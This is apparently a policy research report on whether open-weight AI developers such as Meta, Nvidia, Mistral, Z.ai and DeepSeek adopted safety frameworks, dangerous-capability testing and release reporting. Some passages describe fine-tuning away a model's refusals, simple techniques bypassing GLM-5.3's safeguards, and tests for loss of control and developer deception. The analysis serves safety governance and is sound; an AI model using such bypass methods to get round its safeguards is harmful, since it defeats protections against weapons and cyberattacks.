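# Have open-weight AI developers adopted the safety practices of closed developers?

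## The safety practices, who was pressed to adopt them, and what counts as uptake

A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and people can use it only through the developer's app or programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It was the most capable open-weight model in early December 2026.

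Under pledges and laws that began in 2023, the leading closed developers now publish safety frameworks, test their models for dangerous capabilities, report on safety when they release a model, and run classifiers that catch dangerous requests. It is harder to say how far open-weight developers have adopted these practices, partly because some of the practices depend on the developer running the model.

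### Who runs the model

Moonshot's latest release shows why that assumption matters. The company put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For those twelve days the model was, in practice, closed. Moonshot could have logged every prompt, blocked some of them, banned an abusive customer or taken the model offline. Service-side safeguards like these run on the developer's servers and aren't part of the download. From 4 November, anybody with enough computing power could run a copy that Moonshot couldn't monitor.

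Most open-weight developers also run a hosted service, so service-side safeguards still cover some use of their models. Covering all use would defeat the purpose of releasing the weights, which is to let the models run elsewhere. When Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that giving away the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines.

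Downloaders can also change the model. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, can teach a model a speciality or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no lab can then enforce a guardrail. But developers can still influence safety before the download, when they choose the training data and decide what to test, what to tell the public, and whether to release the weights at all.

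### The four practices

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking levels of dangerous capability to the tests, safeguards and release decisions they require. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025. The core of a framework is usually a capability threshold. Under one of Anthropic's thresholds, stronger safeguards are compulsory if a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nine of the twelve documents contain capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for calling off a deployment.

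Eleven of the twelve also promise to protect the model's weights from theft. That protection can still matter while a developer is deciding whether to release the weights, but publishing them gives away what the rule protects. A framework for open weights therefore has to rely much more on the release decision, because the developer can't undo it.

Developers need dangerous capability tests to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. These tests check whether a model could seriously help with threats such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could escape human control. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the threats that companies most often cover. Some companies also cover self-replication, mass persuasion or deception of the developer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well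 it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions.

The difficult part is elicitation, which means getting the model to show everything it can do. A model that refuses a question, or that has poor tools for a task, will look safer than it is. For a closed model, it's roughly enough to test what a determined user could get from the developer's service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it to be harmful, so a serious test has to include what the model can do after that fine-tuning.

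A release report, also called a model card, system card or technical report, is published with a model and describes its testing and risks. These reports are easy to over-count because open-weight developers usually publish some document so that people know how to run the model, and it may spend dozens of pages on architecture and benchmark scores without mentioning misuse. To count as safety reporting, the document must tell readers which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, how, and with what result. For open-weight models, it should also cover how well the safeguards survive modification.

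A safety classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that ordinary software can block the unsafe ones. A closed developer can apply one to every request. An open-weight developer can do the same on its hosted service, or it can publish a classifier for others to install, as Meta has done since 2023 with its Llama Guard series. But anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out, and someone who means harm will, so a downloadable classifier does nothing to stop a person running the weights on a private machine. It does help well-meaning businesses that worry about what their own customers will type.

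### The pledges and laws

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). The companies promised to ensure their AI products were safe before releasing them. O'Brien and Miller, who covered the announcement, noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Stability, joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

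Some open-weight developers made the promises themselves from the start, so these did not start out as rules for closed developers alone. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model in the same week as the July announcement, and Stability's best-known product was a downloadable image generator.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went much further. The UK government published the terms in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and the companies agreed that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised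 to red-team their models (test them by playing the attacker) and to report publicly on the models' capabilities and limitations.

Meta, France's Mistral AI, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) were on the Seoul list, and all publish weights. MLex (2025) reported four additions in February 2025: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not among the twenty.

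The commitments constrain open-weight developers less than they might seem to. The promise to secure model weights covers only unreleased weights, so publishing them doesn't violate it. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, defined in the text as those at least as capable as the most advanced models. A company whose model trails the best closed one by a few months could plausibly argue that the commitments don't apply to it.

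Instruments backed by law followed in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. According to the passage that METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk for such a model, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk.

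California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. These duties apply whether or not the model's weights are public. "Frontier" means trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and "large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so the framework duty may not cover a small company with a very capable model.

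The federal government finished its own safety framework for advanced models in 2026, but the White House doesn't plan to publish it and is informing only a handful of large companies. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* attacks that decision. The framework is harder to count as pressure on other developers, because they can't adopt a standard they haven't seen.

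The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI) dates from 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
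- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who does the same independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives everybody's reports

The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as industry self-regulation made official, with a vague reference to laws that might come later. It has since acquired some dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. (SpaceX now appears in the list where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stood before.)

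Nvidia publishes model weights as well as making chips, so the December deadline applies directly to an open-weight developer. Meta, Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models. Amazon has not signed the accord, although it made both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments. On 1 December 2026, two days before the six signatories settled their deadlines, it published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. No Chinese company has signed the accord.

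### The open-weight developers and how far behind they are

The main American open-weight developers are Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, Google (with its Gemma models) and OpenAI (with gpt-oss). Smaller ones include Arcee AI, a start-up that began releasing its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large in January 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). The main European developer is Mistral AI. China has more: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai with its GLM models, Alibaba with Qwen, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Ant Group. Cohere in Canada, Sarvam in India and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi also publish weights.

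Several of these companies, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere, offer both closed and open-weight models. Google, for example, sells access to Gemini, which is closed, and releases Gemma's weights for free. A safety practice can therefore spread within one company, when the people who test the closed model run the same tests on the open one. This counts as uptake, but it is weaker evidence that rules on closed developers change what other companies do.

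Open-weight models are close behind closed models in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo. The gaps for earlier flagships were similar. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was 71 days behind on the day its weights were released, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was 130 days behind.

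The gap in cybersecurity looks wider. In October 2026, Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

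None of these figures is very solid. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on private ones. This difference is consistent with some developers tuning their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can read. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer than the measured one. Still, every estimate is in months. These estimates suggest that a government that gets closed developers to act safely has between about three months and most of a year before open models catch up.

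If open-weight developers adopt these safety practices, a rule for closed developers has effects beyond the developers it covers. If they don't, open-weight models with the same capabilities appear some months later without the safeguards.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete software exploits (working attacks on a flaw) by itself. The company gave access to it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

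Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so evidence from other sources is useful. On capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises its finding that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. On safeguards, The Next Web cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which gave the previous version, GLM-5.2, a set of offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them.

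Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had concluded by June that open models had made the argument about restricting Mythos irrelevant. That seems too strong. Defenders used the head start to find those 10,000 vulnerabilities, and Fasano and colleagues grant that an open model with such skills is useful to defenders as well. But once the head start ends, the safeguards on the next downloadable model matter a great deal.

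### Five levels of uptake

"Adopting" a safety practice can mean anything from signing a commitment to cancelling a launch. This report uses a scale from 0 to 4 to distinguish these cases.

- Level 0, none: a company posts weights with installation instructions and benchmark scores, and publishes nothing about misuse.
- Level 1, promised: MiniMax got this far on safety frameworks in February 2025, when it joined the Seoul commitments.
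- Level 2, written down: Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment is a published framework, and by itself it doesn't show that anybody ran a test.
- Level 3, carried out with results published: a company measures how much its model helps with biological weapons and prints the method and the scores in the release report.
- Level 4, shown to have changed a release: Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos Preview is an example from a closed developer. An open-weight developer would get here by, for instance, holding back the weights after a bad test result and saying so.

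Each grade applies to one practice on one model, so the same company can score 3 on its flagship and 0 on a small model it releases a month later. The scale measures how far a practice has gone, not how good it is, so a flimsy test with published scores is still level 3. Level 4 is hard to see from outside, because a developer can retrain a model after a worrying result and launch it without mentioning the change. A lack of level 4 cases is therefore only weak evidence that no developer acts on its test results.

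Grading each practice involves two further questions. The first is whether the developer adapted the practice to weights that others can modify. A framework that relies only on account bans and server-side filters might match a closed developer's framework word for word and still place no restrictions on downloaded copies of the model.

The other question is whether pressure on closed developers caused the uptake, which timing alone can't establish. Meta and Mistral signed pledges in their own names, so the pressure on them was direct. OpenAI may just be applying its internal rules to a model whose weights it releases. Chinese developers answer to their own government, and business customers anywhere may want safety documents whether or not the law requires them. The most convincing case would be a developer that was not covered by any pledge or law, adopted a practice soon after the closed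 companies did, and cited their example as the reason.

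## Published safety frameworks

Most safety frameworks follow the same five steps: name a risk, set a capability threshold, test the model against it, add safeguards if the model crosses it, and decide whether to release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April 2026, is a useful example because it contains numbers and Meta wrote parts of it for open weights.

Meta's framework starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent. Each outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about today without general-purpose AI, and immediate or irremediable in its harm. One such outcome is a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or very large financial losses. Meta writes at least one "threat scenario" for each outcome. In the scenario for this cyberattack, an AI system helps attackers break into a network that has ordinary defences and hold a company to ransom, using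 far less money or time than they would need without frontier AI.

Meta sorts models into three risk levels. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if releasing it would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. All other models are "moderate or lower".

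Testing for the cyber scenario begins with simple capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. A model that scores below 75% in every category counts as moderate risk or lower. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each challenge, and one success is enough. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{10}$, which reaches 75% when $p$ is only about 13%. So a model that usually fails can still reach the threshold. Until Meta has run harder tests, it treats a model that reaches the threshold as high risk and doesn't release it. Results that would confirm the rating include taking over a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms, and producing a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

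Meta may release a high-risk model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then approves the release, orders more tests or asks for more safeguards.

METR identifies nine common elements of safety frameworks. All twelve companies in its December 2025 count promised deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. Only eight set conditions for halting a model's development. Seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, the most important element if outsiders will be able to retrain the model.

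### What carries over to published weights

Publishing a model's weights makes weight security moot, and many of the other safeguards in these frameworks also depend on the developer hosting the model. If a model crosses Meta's cyber threshold, Meta plans to retest it with the safeguards available for that kind of release. Its examples are classifiers, strict rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging, all of which someone who downloads the weights can avoid. Meta also considers giving defenders, such as major software providers, earlier or fuller access than everyone else, but it can do this only until it publishes the weights.

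Developers train refusals into the model itself, so the refusals are included when the weights are released, but they are weak protection. Meta illustrates its biology standard with a test called BioTIER, on which a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical techniques for getting around refusals. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to more than half of the prompts that use those techniques. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as cheap and easy, and cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else.

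An open-weight developer's closest equivalent to an account ban is its licence. Meta's newest open model comes with an acceptable use policy, but Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, expects the company to pursue only egregious violations. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users had used earlier Meta models for military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

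Open-weight developers can still apply the parts of a framework that come before release: the thresholds, the tests and the decision. This makes the baseline against which a model's risk is judged more important. If a framework restricts a model only when it enables something that no other available model does, a developer that releases slightly behind a rival can always argue that the danger already existed, and the rival can argue the same next time. The first version of Meta's framework left room for this argument because it set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. OpenAI avoids the problem for biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, according to the passages that METR quotes. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI.

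### Who kept the Seoul promise

Twenty companies had promised to publish a framework by February 2025, and the twelve on METR's list all come from that group. The eight that were still not on the list ten months after the deadline are IBM, Inflection, Samsung, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. At least six of these eight publish model weights.

Many of the twelve developers also publish the weights of some models, usually while keeping others closed. The table gives METR's findings for seven of the twelve. Meta's column describes its first framework.

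| Element | Meta | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon | Nvidia | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weight security | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Conditions for halting development | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
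| Timing of tests | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

All seven companies have rules for keeping weights secret, but Nvidia and Cohere lack most of the elements that would help a company decide whether to publish its weights.

### Meta

Meta published its first framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, when its Llama models were the best-known open-weight models in the West. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta released the Llama 4 models with open weights that spring, and Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of them against the framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing results, so Meta hadn't broken a promise. Meta is therefore at level 2 (written down) for Llama 4.

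The 2026 version is a real improvement for open weights. Meta announced that it would apply the same standards to every frontier deployment, whether open or closed, and added loss of control as a third area of risk. For each release Meta now promises a "preparedness report" with test results, safeguards and the reasons for the decision. Three rules deal directly with downloadable models:

- When Meta considers releasing weights, it first trains the model further in the dangerous subject, to estimate the most that a user could get out of it.
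- When it tests the safeguards, it assumes an attacker who can change the model's behaviour through more training. For a closed model, it assumes an attacker who can only send prompts.
- If Meta opens a model that had been closed, it updates the preparedness report.

Read literally, the second rule means Meta could release a high-risk model for download only if its safeguards survived retraining, which with current methods would come close to a ban. But Meta says only that it would "consider" attackers who retrain the model, so the rule can be read less strictly.

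Another change goes the other way. Under the first framework, in the passage METR quotes, Meta would "stop development" of a critical model whose risk it couldn't mitigate. The corresponding sentence in the new version no longer contains those words. The new heading is "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. In practice the two rules may lead to the same decision, but the old one was easier for an outsider to check. (Some closed developers have loosened their frameworks as well.)

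By the time Meta improved its framework, it had largely moved to closed models. Its Muse models were available only through its own products and programming interface, and it did not announce until August 2026 that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). Its current flagship series, Muse Wonder, is closed. Meta introduced the series on 12 October as available through its programming interface and coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026), and Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep it proprietary. The improved framework is therefore weak evidence that open-weight developers in general have adopted the practice, because a company with a closed flagship had the same reasons to write one as OpenAI or Google.

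Three days after Muse Wonder, though, Meta applied its framework to a downloadable model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that Meta had assessed under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", apparently a new name for the same rules. Meta wrote that the model met the thresholds for release and that detailed results were in the model card. Meta had also given the model extra safety training, which was meant to make it more robust against misuse when it runs without outside guardrails, according to the model card, which Lambert quotes. Lambert thinks the model is probably a retrained Muse Spark 1.2, and that the safety training lowered its score on a general capability index by about one point.

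This puts Muse Spark Open at level 3, with two reservations. On release day, the full evaluation report was listed as "available soon". Meta's rules allow this because they call for a report "in a timely manner", but a report published after the weights can't help anyone object before the release. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether the model was moderate risk from the start or became so through safety training. This distinction matters much more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because people who download the weights can undo safety training.

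The case falls short of level 4. Meta changed the model before releasing its weights, but it attributed the change to considerations specific to open weights and did not report a bad test result.

### Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Mistral

OpenAI and Google wrote their frameworks for closed products and later had open models to apply them to. The thresholds transfer fairly well. Google defines its "Critical Capability Levels" by the danger a model would pose without mitigation, which suits open models because users can remove the mitigations. A model meets OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology, as quoted by METR, if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Neither definition depends on who runs the model.

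Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, but it may have no such safeguards for downloadable weights. OpenAI avoided this problem when it released gpt-oss in August 2025 by testing copies it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm and concluding that even these stayed below "high". This testing puts gpt-oss at level 3. Google's framework alone puts the Gemma models at level 2, and anything higher depends on the test results Google publishes for each model.

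Microsoft, which publishes the weights of its small Phi models, grades each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. A model can be rated "low" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it "does not respond" to questions about them. This definition suits open weights badly, because a model that knows the answers but refuses to give them would qualify, and users could fine-tune it to remove the refusals. Microsoft commits to eliciting full capabilities, and its testers may well check what a model can do without its refusals, but the definition doesn't require them to. Microsoft is at level 2.

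Amazon is also at level 2. Its framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and requires the development team to apply "appropriate safeguards" if a model crosses a critical threshold. The meaning of that phrase has mattered more since Amazon released Ergo, because a safeguard on a hosted service could be a filter or a ban, but one for Ergo would have to be built into the model itself or be a decision to keep the weights private.

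Open models are central to Nvidia's work on AI models, but according to METR, its framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for calling off a release. Nvidia assigns each model a risk category based on its capabilities, level of autonomy and intended use. Intended use is a reasonable criterion for a product with a known customer, but a poor one for a downloadable model, because the person who downloads it chooses the use. Nvidia does say when it would halt development, and its framework counts as level 2. Cohere, also at level 2, concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. METR does not list biological weapons among the threats Cohere's framework covers.

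Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but was still missing from METR's list in December 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found only a framework for moderating user inputs, with no testing for dangerous capabilities. They also noted reports that Mistral had committed to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a safety framework for models with systemic risk. Signatories submit that framework to the EU's AI Office but don't always have to publish it in full, so Mistral may have one that outsiders can't read. On the public evidence, Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute are both at level 1 (promised).

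### The Chinese developers

Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. According to METR, neither Zhipu nor the two later signatories, MiniMax and 01.ai, had published a framework by December 2025, so all three are at level 1. Z.ai is the most important of the three. Its GLM-5.3 led Epoch AI's index of open models' cyber skills in October 2026, more than two years after the company promised to publish thresholds.

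China also has its own pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, organised it. Singer finds that some of its language is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, and thinks they directly inspired it. The companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures responsible for security. They also promised suitable safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul text doesn't mention.

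The Chinese commitments, however, omit the Seoul promise that produced frameworks, which was to set red lines and plan what to do if a model reached one. A company could therefore keep all its Chinese commitments without ever writing down a level of risk at which it would withhold a model. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

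For this reason the Chinese pledge counts as level 1 for testing and transparency, and level 0 for frameworks. DeepSeek was at level 0 until it published a policy in December 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot didn't sign at Seoul either, and none was on METR's list a year earlier. On that evidence they belong at level 0, although the list doesn't cover anything they may have published during 2026.

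Even so, the pledge could matter more than a voluntary promise would in the West. The industry ministry also oversees the think tank that announced it. Singer notes that working groups of the same alliance drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became a foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this happened again, the state would set Chinese developers' thresholds.

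A Chinese template for such thresholds already exists. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that publishes its models' weights, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, released version 1 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its red lines mark intolerable risk, and its yellow lines serve as an early warning. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine precautions. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a deliberate decision to go ahead, and at the red line it has to stop. The framework covers areas including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, so its contents are close to those of a Western framework.

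The laboratory also tested a range of recent models against these lines and reported that none had crossed a red line. This puts the laboratory at level 2 or higher. It is much weaker evidence about the companies that make China's strongest open models, because a template binds only the developers that adopt it. Still, since July 2025 Chinese companies have been able to adopt a domestic framework instead of a foreign one.

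Lambert estimated in October 2026 that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American start-up Reflection. By that estimate, the companies with written frameworks were mainly those whose open models were behind, which is a problem for anyone hoping that frameworks govern open weights.

### Are the frameworks too vague to matter?

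A developer that publishes a framework also interprets it, runs the tests and decides whether its models have passed. Özcan and colleagues argue that nobody outside a company can verify that it follows its rules or that the rules work. They add that one company can, after hardly any evaluation, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

Under its published framework, Meta will develop a critical model only if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", and it will protect that model's weights as far as is "commercially practicable". Two Meta executives decide whether these standards are met. Meta also has internal checks, including anonymous reporting of violations by employees and oversight by the board, but none of the people involved are independent of the company.

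Meta argues that the science of evaluation is not developed enough for a fixed list of tests, and that rules tied to today's benchmarks would soon be out of date. It also withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios for security reasons, which seems fair for a document about biological weapons. But neither point explains why its language about decisions is vague. The 75% rule shows that Meta can write a precise threshold, and it could replace the number whenever the test became too easy.

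Another of its replies, which applies only to open weights, is that anyone can examine a model once it is public and check the developer's claims. This is true, and a closed developer can't offer as much outside scrutiny. But outsiders find the problems only after copies of the model have spread.

Safety frameworks also rely less on self-enforcement than they did when Özcan and colleagues wrote. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that ignores its own rules may now be breaking the law. This could make companies follow their frameworks more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to keep the wording loose.

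Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a broader case for wide release in *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls a balance of power the foundation of safety and argues that concentrating AI in a few institutions is itself dangerous. If he is right, a framework that keeps too many models closed also creates danger. The argument doesn't imply that every model should be open, and Meta's own rules bar any release of a model that stays at high risk after mitigation.

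## Developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities

A safety framework has no effect until someone, usually the developer, tests a model against it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main methods. Automated tests score a model on a fixed set of problems. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to give dangerous help. Uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

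### What a closed developer tests

In 2025, OpenAI ran much the same tests for dangerous capabilities on o3, a closed model, and on gpt-oss, whose weights it published. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the tests.

The biology tests mostly check whether a model could replace the experienced scientist that a beginner would otherwise need. One consists of long questions about each stage of making a biological threat. In another, ProtocolQA, the model gets a common lab procedure with a serious mistake in it, along with the failed result, and has to say how to fix the procedure. A multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, which is what people in a field know but rarely write down. OpenAI also built a test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own labs. The procedures aren't online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised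 the answers.

To test its model's cyberattack capabilities, OpenAI used more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges and five "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where the model has to plan and carry out an attack with several steps.

Loss of control is harder to test directly. OpenAI's closest equivalent was a set of tests for AI self-improvement, in which the model had to fix real software bugs, reproduce code changes by OpenAI's own engineers, and replicate published AI research. The worry is that a model that could do all this might help develop its successors faster than people can check the work.

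A raw score means little without a baseline, usually human experts or an earlier model, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to outperform experts. On the tacit knowledge test, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is simpler. OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below its "high" risk threshold, so a model that scores lower than o3 on these tests should be below the threshold too. But if OpenAI was wrong about o3, it would repeat the mistake for every model it compares with o3.

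A test that finds a dangerous capability is more informative than one that finds none, because the developer may always have missed a better way to draw out the model's abilities. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

### What has to change for open weights

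A developer that plans to publish weights has to test both the model without service-side safeguards and modified copies of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of open weights.

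There are two kinds of modification to test: removing the model's refusals, and training it further in a dangerous subject to make it more capable. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made both changes to gpt-oss. They note that earlier open-weight developers, including Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe prompts.

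Testing for harmful answers isn't enough because it measures how often a model complies with dangerous requests, while a test of dangerous capability measures how useful the answers are when it does comply. The released version of gpt-oss would have passed a test for harmful answers easily. It scored about 0% on the long biology questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI had removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

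The developer also has to decide how skilled an attacker to assume. A novice probably can't retrain a large model but can use a copy that someone else has modified, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single modified copy can spread to many users. A developer worried about unskilled attackers should therefore still test what the model could do after a skilled person modifies it. Tse and colleagues also want open-weight developers to take precautions at lower levels of capability than closed developers do, because open-weight developers can't rely on access controls to reduce the risk.

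Testing only the model itself can miss some risks. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

The case for extra testing is less clear for loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Wallace and colleagues also didn't train gpt-oss for self-improvement. They thought the model was far from the threshold and that a little more training wouldn't change that.

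### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

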